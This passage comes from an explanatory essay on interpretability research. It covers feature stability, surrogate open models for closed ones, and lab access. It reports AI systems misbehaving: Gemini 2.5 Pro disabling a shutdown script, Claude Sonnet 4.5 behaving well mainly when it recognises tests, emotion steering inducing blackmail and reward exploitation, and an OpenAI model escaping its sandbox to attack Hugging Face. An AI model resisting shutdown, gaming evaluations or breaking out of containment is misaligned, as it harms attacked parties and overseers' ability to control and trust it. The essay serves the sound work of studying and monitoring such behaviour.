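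A completeness test exposes the problem. Removing "either" and "both" from the full network changes none of its answers, but removing them from the first researcher's circuit leaves nothing of the circuit. Someone who had read only that researcher's paper might have expected the full network to lose the behaviour too. GPT-2 small's backup heads show that language models can have the same kind of redundancy.

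The result also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. If the researcher had never tested the case where both statements are true, a circuit with only the "either" neuron would have passed every test.

A successful prediction about a new case is stronger evidence for an explanation than another good score on the original prompts, because the prediction could easily have failed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the strategy of the company's interpretability team, gives several examples of such predictions. A researcher who thinks a certain phrase in a prompt makes a model deceptive can predict that a minimal edit to the phrase will stop the deception. Similarly, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

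### Networks with random weights

The dead salmon seemed to have brain activity because the analysis tested many locations and some passed by chance. Neural networks have even more locations to test. Suppose a researcher searches the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for any that perfectly separate 10 prompts about Texas from 10 about Washington. Even if the neurons' activations had nothing to do with the state, each neuron would have about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the prompts perfectly, so the researcher should expect to find about five that do.

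With 20 prompts of each kind, the expected number falls below 0.00001. Testing the five neurons on new prompts would also eliminate most of them.

A method can find real structure that has nothing to do with what the network learned, and testing more prompts does not solve this problem. To check for it, a researcher can replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. A transformer with random weights still starts from an embedding for each token, and its residual stream still carries some information about which word is at each position. A probe might therefore tell "Dallas" from "Seattle" in an untrained network, and a sparse autoencoder might learn a clear feature for "Dallas".

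If the features look as convincing in the random network as in the trained one, they are mainly evidence about the text and the method. They might still be real features of the trained network, which also has to represent words, but the researcher would need other evidence to show that training produced them. This problem affects causal claims about a behaviour less, because a random network doesn't answer "Austin" and so has no two-step route through "Texas" for a method to find.

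Poor tools can also make a network look messier than it is. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, but the tool used only the text before each activation.

### Rewording the prompt

An explanation should stay the same when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which it changes. An auditor reads the most active features on a request about growing a culture. These features describe cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features describe workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

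Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders on five small open models. They listed the 20 most active features for a sentence, reworded the sentence and listed them again. In the mildest test they replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In a stronger test they replaced every content word before the word of interest, and in the strongest they had a language model rephrase the sentence.

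They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of 20 features share 14, the index is 14/26, or 0.54, which can make the overlap look smaller than it is. The table gives the average index over all layers and the approximate number of shared features it corresponds to.

| Model and tool | One synonym | Shared, out of 20 | Full rephrasing | Shared, out of 20 |
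|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 11 | 0.13 | 5 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 18 | 0.54 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 18 | 0.54 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 15 | 0.31 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 16 | 0.42 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 13 | 0.20 | 7 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% and 95%, which match the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the least stable case. Elsewhere the features were often much more stable. Even so, a safety monitor that relies on one particular feature would be less reliable if a third of the top features changed whenever someone rephrased a request.

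Some of this instability may come from the models. Ladner and Althoff report that substituting one synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and in those cases its features should change too. Some WordNet synonyms may also fit a different sense of the word and so change the sentence's meaning. A fairer test of the tools would use only rewordings that people judge equivalent and that leave the model's output unchanged.

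### A guarantee instead of a sample

Trying many rewordings can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are no worse ones. A sentence with eight replaceable words and five choices for each has 390,625 versions. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose a way to bound the error for a whole set of activations at once. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model at a layer if, for every activation h in the set,

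‖h − SAE(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest error in any single entry of the vector. If the activation is (1, 0) and the autoencoder returns (0.8, 0.1), the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, so the left side is 0.2. For a transcoder, the condition compares its output with that of the MLP it replaces:

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ

Finding the smallest δ that works is usually too hard, so researchers look for a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they search for an activation with a large error, since δ must be at least as large as that error. For the upper bound, they use a verifier, a program that calculates a region certain to contain every possible error. The verifier treats the model's computation and its replacement as two branches of one network whose output is the difference between them.

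Ideally, the verifier would start with a set containing every possible combination of synonyms and follow it through the whole model, but current verifiers cannot handle a model that large. Ladner and Althoff instead generate some rewordings, record their activations at each layer and take the smallest convex region that contains them all. The guarantee covers every point in that region, including points that no sentence produces. A rewording they did not try could still produce an activation outside the region, where the guarantee does not apply.

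For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff certified that δ was below 1. Rewording changes the model's own residual stream by about that much at some points, so even this error is not negligible. Errors were larger in later layers, and they suggest these may be too large for the features there to mean much. Both the errors they found and the limits they certified grew, so the trend isn't just a weakness of the verifier. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, as expected, because transcoders have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

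Training can reduce the errors. Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the whole region of possible errors small. The certified limit on the errors fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But only two or three of the original top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording. They attributed this largely to GPT-2's own fragility, since the retrained autoencoder followed the model more closely.

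The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers only tools that stand in for part of a model, and only models of at most about two billion parameters. A patching experiment on the original network does not depend on such a tool. Studying the network's own neurons, as Cammarata advises, would avoid the reconstruction error too, but neurons can also respond differently to a reworded prompt.

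### Comparing with something simpler

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still be no more useful than one that takes less work to produce. Google DeepMind's interpretability team learned this from sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. The team measured progress mostly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would allow them to do.

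Practical tasks were more informative. Classifiers using a few autoencoder features generally did not cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text than ordinary probes did. The team had good reason to predict that they would. An ordinary probe can use any of thousands of numbers, including some that happen to track the label only in the training data, whereas a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up such coincidences. Autoencoders also gave poor results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

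Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends collecting labelled examples instead. It therefore gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release produced a similar result. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

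This is one of the clearest cases in which access to activations changed what developers knew about a commercial model. But subtracting a direction could have made the model behave badly for some other reason. Google DeepMind says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Sometimes the simplest method needs no access to the model's internals. In another Google DeepMind investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied.

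Testing two methods only separately can undervalue the weaker one if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text catches 90% of lies and a probe catches 80%. If their misses are independent, the two together would miss only 2% of lies, compared with 10% for the text monitor alone. A good baseline comparison should therefore also test the methods together.

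### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a model's behaviour, so they sometimes build a known one into a model. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. The organisers could then compare each answer with the actual goal. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which autoencoders have been useful, and this is better evidence of their value than a low reconstruction error.

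To find out what internal access adds, the organisers of such a test need at least two groups with the same time and skills. One group can only send prompts, while the other can also read and change activations. If both groups find the planted goal, the test shows that the tools can work but not that they were necessary. Including some models with no planted goal also helps, because a team that expects to find one may report one that isn't there.

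Planted answers have exposed failures too. Donnelly and colleagues knew what their model's "§" meant, but none of their tools could reliably predict it.

Results from these tests may not apply to ordinary models. A few days of fine-tuning might leave an obvious trace that a goal acquired over months of training would not. It could also produce an odd mechanism that causes tools that work well elsewhere to give wrong results. Google DeepMind considers specially constructed models artificial enough that researchers can end up studying quirks that do not generalise, and it wants projects that use them to meet a higher standard.

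Researchers can also fit a tool too closely to the test. For example, a lie detector that only recognises a model thinking "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set of clumsy lies but miss a careful one.

### Full understanding or demonstrated usefulness

These checks don't settle what researchers should aim for. Many originally hoped to explain entire networks. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had moved from that goal to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that can show progress on it, and tries simple methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 test as part of its case for the change.

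The team gave two main reasons. First, models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and gaming their rewards, so researchers no longer had to rely on toy examples. Second, the team and others had made disappointingly little progress towards complete explanations. Autoencoders still had large errors, and self-repair made causal experiments hard to interpret. Models were also writing long chains of reasoning and using tools over many steps, so an explanation of one forward pass covered less and less of what they did.

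Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to continue. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and would judge it by what it makes possible rather than by reconstruction error. For exploratory projects, it suggests setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (December 3, 2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to break networks into parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

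Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new demands than with disappointment. One reason is that reading a model's text may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods like the one that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will work less often, and developers will need monitors that read activations.

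The other is that models have done real things that need explaining. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. It has shifted its emphasis but still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

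*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this approach will lead researchers to pursue the wrong work. Interpretability requires more resources than testing a model from the outside, but the pragmatic standard compares it with methods that don't need those resources. Researchers then continue the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that taught them the most. The essay recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. It gives natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, as an example of work that commits to neither. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

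A related objection is that people often can't predict what a scientific discovery will be useful for, so a two-week limit could end the most important projects early. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work to do. The team answers that researchers already find open-ended work more attractive, so one more person would probably contribute more on a practical problem. This argument depends on how the field currently divides its effort, and it would become weaker if most large teams followed the same advice.

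The strongest argument for complete understanding is that it might help people predict what models will do in situations nobody has tested. testingthewaters cites the original motivation for studying transformer circuits, which was that models keep showing unexpected behaviour after release, and reverse-engineering might help people anticipate problems even in models that do not exist yet. An accurate account of how a model decides what to say might offer some assurance about new kinds of lies, which a probe that detects today's lies does not.

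That argument matters only if complete understanding is achievable, and Cammarata is more optimistic about that than either lab. He expects research on a network's own neurons to go quickly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. He describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. However, InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and his feeling that he understands it does not satisfy any of the six checks.

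The idea has still attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

In practice, the two standards overlap more than the dispute suggests. A monitor that catches misconduct is useful even if nobody knows exactly why it works. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system is useful only if its explanation is true, and there may be no score that shows whether it is. Investigators can still test the explanation by using it to predict what the model would have done if one detail had been different, then replaying the incident with that detail changed.

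## Drawing conclusions about a closed model from an open one

Most of these checks require the weights of the model being explained. Outsiders who want to know how a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra reaches an answer usually study an open model (the surrogate) and assume that the closed one (the target) works the same way.

### Why a mechanism might carry over, and why it might not

As far as outsiders know, the leading closed models are, like open ones, transformers trained to predict similar text, so an open model and a closed one could easily develop the same way of recalling a state's capital. Some discoveries carry over from open models to closed ones. For example, prompts that got past an open model's safeguards also got past those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

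The general form of this idea is universality, the third claim in *Zoom In*. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models use similar algorithms but may represent them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version, while the evidence for the strong version is more fragile. They warn that if only the weak version is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another.

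The best-known argument for convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical picture of the world, even when some models learn from images and others from text. Similarity scores between models rose with model size. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance. With a limited number of test items, many widely used scores rise as the models' vectors gain more entries, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs and two 96-layer models have 9,216, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by coincidence.

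To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's vector for a dog might be paired with the other's vector for a bridge. They recalculated the score many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched in which items are close neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the overall and local scores also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Shared neighbours are a good reason to look for a concept in the target, but they don't show which direction represents it or what the model does with it.

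There are also reasons to expect open and closed models to differ. The open models that researchers know best are much smaller than frontier models, and outsiders don't know the architecture of most closed models. Developers also train their models differently after the initial text prediction, which can matter a great deal. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested Qwen 2.5 models on true-or-false questions. Larger chat versions separated true from false more clearly, but the base versions hardly separated them at any size.

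### What two log-probabilities reveal

Chlenski and colleagues also measured how well open models stand in for closed ones. They used the difference between two log-probabilities because a closed model's interface provides it and it has a definite meaning inside the model.

Let z be the model's final internal vector, after rescaling, and let u_t be the unembedding's vector for token t. The token's logit is the dot product z · u_t, so softmax gives

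log P(t) = z · u_t − C

Here C is the logarithm of the sum of e^(z · u_s) over every token s in the vocabulary. An interface that returns only a few log-probabilities does not reveal C. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

This difference is called the log-odds. It equals z · v, which is the projection of z onto the direction v that separates the two answers, multiplied by the length of v. In the earlier example, "Austin" and "Houston" had logits of 5 and 3. Their log-probabilities are about −0.143 and −2.143, which also differ by 2. An outsider can therefore calculate z · v from the log-probabilities without knowing z or v.

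If removing a sentence from the prompt changes z to z′, the log-odds fall by (z − z′) · v. Chlenski and colleagues call this the sentence's attribution. Suppose v is (1, 0), z is (2, 1) and z′ is (0.5, 3). The log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5, so the attribution is 1.5, while z moves 2.5 units. In another model, z might move the same distance at right angles to v, and the attribution would be zero.

### The Surrogate Fidelity study

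Chlenski and colleagues used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. They removed each prompt's sentences one at a time, including the instructions and question, for a total of 27,516 removals.

The researchers tested eleven models from four families. They ran five themselves: four Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the other six through interfaces and treated them as closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llamas. Those Llamas are open-weight, so half of the 30 "open-to-closed" pairs have no truly closed target.

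They measured agreement with r², the square of the correlation. An r² of 1 means that a straight line fitted to the two models' values predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's, and an r² of 0 means that the line doesn't help at all. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

| Type of fidelity | What it compares | Open to closed | Open to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | 0.67 | 0.65 |
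| Attribution | The effect of removing each sentence on the log-odds | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mechanistic: attention | How much attention each sentence receives, averaged over all heads | – | 0.90 |
| Mechanistic: distance | How far each removal moves the final vector | – | 0.84 |
| Mechanistic: direction | How closely that movement lines up with v | – | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | The surrogate's attention against the target's attributions | 0.001 | 0.005 |

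Researchers can measure prediction and attribution fidelity with only log-probabilities. Measuring mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models, and measuring cross-level fidelity requires access to the surrogate's internals.

Attention patterns were very similar across open models, but attention predicted almost none of the effects of removing sentences. This is partly because attention is never negative, while removing a sentence can shift the answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in its size. Some of that 20% came from the question itself, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. Similar attention patterns in two models are therefore weak evidence that the models use the text in the same way.

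### What an r² of 0.40 permits one to say

An attribution fidelity of 0.40 means that the surrogate's attributions account for 40% of the variation in the target's. It doesn't measure what share of their mechanisms the models have in common, or what share of sentences the surrogate gets right. Using the surrogate to predict the effect of each removal on the target would make the typical error only about 23% smaller than guessing the average effect every time.

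The models' attributions still agree more than sentence role and position would predict. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where both models gave the same answers. The median pair's r² fell to 0.175. For passage sentences alone, r² was only 0.017 after shuffling, compared with a median of 0.37 for open-to-closed pairs without shuffling. Random variation between runs of the closed models can't explain the remaining disagreement, since that variation alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.91.

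Much of the 0.67 for predictions comes from both models telling true statements from false ones, so the lower 0.40 for attributions does not show that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. For questions whose correct answer is "true", the open-to-closed medians were 0.43 for predictions and 0.39 for attributions. When both models also answered correctly, the median for predictions fell to 0.19, below the 0.53 for attributions. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs of models that scored well on it nearly always scored well on attribution too.

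Agreement between the two models also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the same sentence had the most influence on both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. In that third, a random guess would identify GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would identify it 63% of the time. Researchers can calculate the ranking from the surrogate alone, so it can help them decide when to rely on the surrogate, whereas Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help with this.

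Surrogates are less useful for explaining a target's mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third.

The results may not apply to other tasks. All the main tests involved choosing from a few fixed answers. Agreement was lower on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, where the open-to-closed medians were 0.20 for predictions and 0.13 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences from BoolQ prompts gave an attribution fidelity of only 0.13. The closed models are now old, and the study left out Claude and GPT-5 because their interfaces did not provide log-probabilities. Removing text also shows only which inputs matter, and two models could depend on the same sentence but process it with different circuits.

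### Emotions in Claude, Gemma and Apertus

Researchers can also test whether mechanisms carry over by trying to reproduce a lab's findings on open models. In 2026 Anthropic researchers averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations over stories about each of 171 emotions. The main differences between the resulting vectors matched two scales from psychology, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Steering Claude with these vectors made it more likely to attempt blackmail or exploit flaws in how a task was scored.

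In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed the same procedure with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. The correlation with people's ratings of valence was 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. For arousal, it was 0.67, compared with 0.66 for Claude, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. Gemma's embedding table already had a valence correlation of 0.48, before any layer had run. Some of the similarity between models may therefore come from how people use emotion words rather than from a shared computation.

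van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Gemma the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed, while in Apertus it stayed near zero for the first half of the network. Someone who knew only where to find valence in Gemma could have missed it in Apertus. Arousal was weaker in both models, never above 0.45, and depended on which model had written the stories. Anthropic had not released its code, so van der Ben and colleagues had to reconstruct the method, which could explain some of the differences.

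Neither study tested whether the vectors change behaviour, so neither provides evidence that the blackmail result applies beyond Claude.

### Which models plan a rhyme

Causal results have been harder to repeat. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it represents possible rhymes at the line break, and that these affect the words leading up to the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave one of Anthropic's prompts, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model continued with a rhyming line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the paper found no evidence that it had planned the rhyme. Suppressing features for "habit" changed the preceding words in Claude but not in Gemma. The paper suggests that Gemma improvises, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

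Size alone doesn't explain the difference. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched Gemma 3 27B to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and they traced most of the effect to five attention heads. The same replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also found little planning at the start of the second line in the open models it studied, which retrieved the rhyme near the end of that line.

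A researcher who used Gemma 3 27B as a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku would have been roughly right about where the rhyme is planned, but using the much larger Llama would have led to the wrong conclusion. Neither the couplets nor the probes would have revealed the mistake.

### Noticing an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic added a direction representing a concept to Claude's activations, then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time.

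Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in control runs without an injection. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying it. At one setting that worked well for detection, 29% of the time the injection also led Qwen to answer that it felt as though it had hands, so some of its reports probably come from a tendency to answer yes.

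The basic result therefore also held in the open models, but the evidence from them suggests a more modest interpretation. Applying that interpretation to Claude would again mean drawing a conclusion about a closed model from open ones.

Some results also differ between open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving Qwen2.5-32B a document about introspection improved its ability to detect injections, but the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes ways to make open models report injections more often, including removing a direction involved in refusing requests. This suggests that safety training can affect how often a model reports an injection, so there is little reason to expect the same rate in a model with different training.

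Nanda independently replicated some of Anthropic's J-space findings on an open-weight model. The replication was for a set of commentaries that Anthropic published, which also includes one by Dehaene and Naccache (2026).

### How to word the claim

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a surrogate works instead of assuming it. Suppose an insurer uses a closed model to decide which claims to refer to a human, and a researcher has found a circuit in Qwen 2.5 14B that makes referral more likely for certain postcodes. Before saying anything about the closed model, the researcher can take these steps:

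1. Record the exact version of both models and the date. Developers can change a hosted model without telling users. In the Meta study, Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.
2. Compare the two models' answers on realistic claims, looking separately at those that should and should not be referred. If the answers differ a lot, choose another surrogate.
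3. Change only the postcode and measure the effect on both models. If the closed model doesn't provide log-probabilities, sample its answer many times. With 100 samples, a probability near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.
4. Shuffle the effects to see how much agreement arises without the postcode, and repeat some runs to see how much the closed model varies by itself.

The wording of the conclusion then depends on which tests the researcher has done.

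| What the researcher has tested | What they can write |
|---|---|
| The circuit in Qwen | "Qwen 2.5 14B uses this circuit. We did not test the insurer's model." |
| Also, the two models' answers | "The insurer's model gives similar answers on these claims, but may reach them differently." |
| Also, the effect of changing the postcode | "Changing the postcode affects both models similarly. The insurer's model may use a similar mechanism." |
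| An intervention on the closed model's own activations | "The insurer's model uses this mechanism on the claims we tested." |

Outsiders normally can't run the last test, but for many purposes they don't need to. The third test is direct evidence that the insurer's model treats postcodes differently, whatever circuit is responsible.

Failing to find a mechanism in a surrogate is weaker evidence than finding one. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have a deception circuit even if researchers find none in a sparse autoencoder or other stand-in for part of the model. The same caution applies to a separate open model, which never had to match the target's activations. Someone who looked for rhyme planning at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B would have found almost none, and would have been wrong to conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan rhymes there.

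## Research inside frontier labs and the terms on which outsiders join it

Staff at a frontier lab can intervene directly on its closed models, so they don't have to rely on a surrogate model. Outsiders can occasionally join them, but the terms of their access determine what they can examine and disclose.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show what this access makes possible. The model's perfect score on the company's alignment tests could mean that it behaved well everywhere, or only when it thought it was being tested. In either case it would behave well in a test it recognised, so more of the same tests could not show which explanation was right.

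Changing the model's activations during the tests could help. Subtracting the direction for evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researchers ran 300 tests in each condition, a model that misbehaved 8% of the time would do so in about 24 of them, and the chance of seeing no misbehavior would be less than one in a billion. The bigger worry is still that the subtraction had side effects. Comparing it with subtracting random directions would help rule that out.

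Outsiders can check some of this work but not the central result.

| Claim | What a check requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves well on the tests | The tests and text access | Any user who has the tests |
| It sometimes remarks that it is in a test | Text, and preferably the raw reasoning | Any user, in part |
| Subtracting the direction raises misaligned behaviour to about 8% | Changing Sonnet 4.5's activations | Anthropic, or someone it lets in |
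| The same method affects other models | Changing an open model's activations | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |

Heidari and colleagues did something close to the last of these when they added an evaluation-awareness direction to four open models, which made the models talk more about being tested. This makes Anthropic's result more believable, but it does not confirm the 8% figure or show that Sonnet 4.5 would behave the same way.

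Anthropic's researchers also use model internals in a more exploratory way. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual procedure in the June 2026 collection in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey discussed the Jacobian lens. Researchers find transcripts in which a model does something worrying, then look for important sparse autoencoder features that were active at the time, such as features for distress or evaluation awareness. They can use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or build an attribution graph around them.

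The procedure is laborious because a sparse autoencoder produces a separate list of features at every token. Even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the words the model used. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to pick out relevant groups of features, but still found it unwieldy to study transcripts this way.

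### Explaining an attack that has already happened

In 2026 researchers had real misconduct by AI systems to explain. An OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Claude also hacked outside companies during tests of this kind. These attacks are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to near-term safety work.

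An attack leaves a transcript, so investigators can start with the procedure that Der, Kamath and Thompson describe. They would find the step at which the model switched from the assigned task to the attack and list the features active there. A feature that normally responds to fictional scenarios would suggest that the model was treating the target as simulated. To test this, the investigators could replay the incident with that feature suppressed and count how often the attack still happens. If the attacks stop, treating the target as simulated probably contributed. If they happen just as often, the feature may have been active for some other reason.

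Some useful experiments need only text, but outsiders can't run them because they don't have the model or the environment it worked in. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* describes the tests its contributors would run if they had unrestricted access to OpenAI. One of their main questions is whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to attack Hugging Face. To test this, they would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers were closely monitoring its progress and see how its behaviour changed.

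Suppose the model attacked in 40 of 200 replays without the warning and 10 of 200 with it. It would be reasonable to conclude that the model could tell the attack was unwelcome, at least once the warning prompted it to consider this. If the warning made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have understood that the attack was forbidden, or it might have understood and attacked anyway. A probe for forbidden actions could help distinguish the two, provided it had already worked on cases with known answers.

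Outsiders can verify what a model did more easily than they can verify the explanation for it. For example, a company attacked by an AI model can check its server logs to see what the model did, but the logs don't contain the model's activations.

OpenAI got outside help from two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, with OpenAI employee Tomek Korbak as their technical contact, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders also spoke several times that summer with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, while staff were trying to understand security breaches inside and outside the company.

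### Working for a lab

The most direct way to study a closed model is to work for the lab that developed it. An employee can read and change the model's activations if the job requires it, and can ask colleagues why they trained it in a particular way. These informal explanations matter because activations do not come with a record of what the developers intended.

The employer controls that access, however, and can end it. Someone who leaves a lab can no longer rerun the experiment behind a result, though they may still understand it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Korbak. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its plans for outside evaluators.

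### Fellowships

A fellowship lets someone work with a lab's researchers for a limited time, but not necessarily on the lab's own models. Der, Kamath and Thompson's study, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

The study tried to make transcripts less unwieldy. A conversation consists of turns, each written by the user or the model. For a turn of T tokens, the researchers averaged the residual stream at one layer over all its positions:

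m = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct m, the average of a turn's token vectors, instead of each vector separately. If 50 features are active per vector, an ordinary autoencoder produces 25,000 feature activations for a 500-token turn, while the turn-averaged one produces 50.

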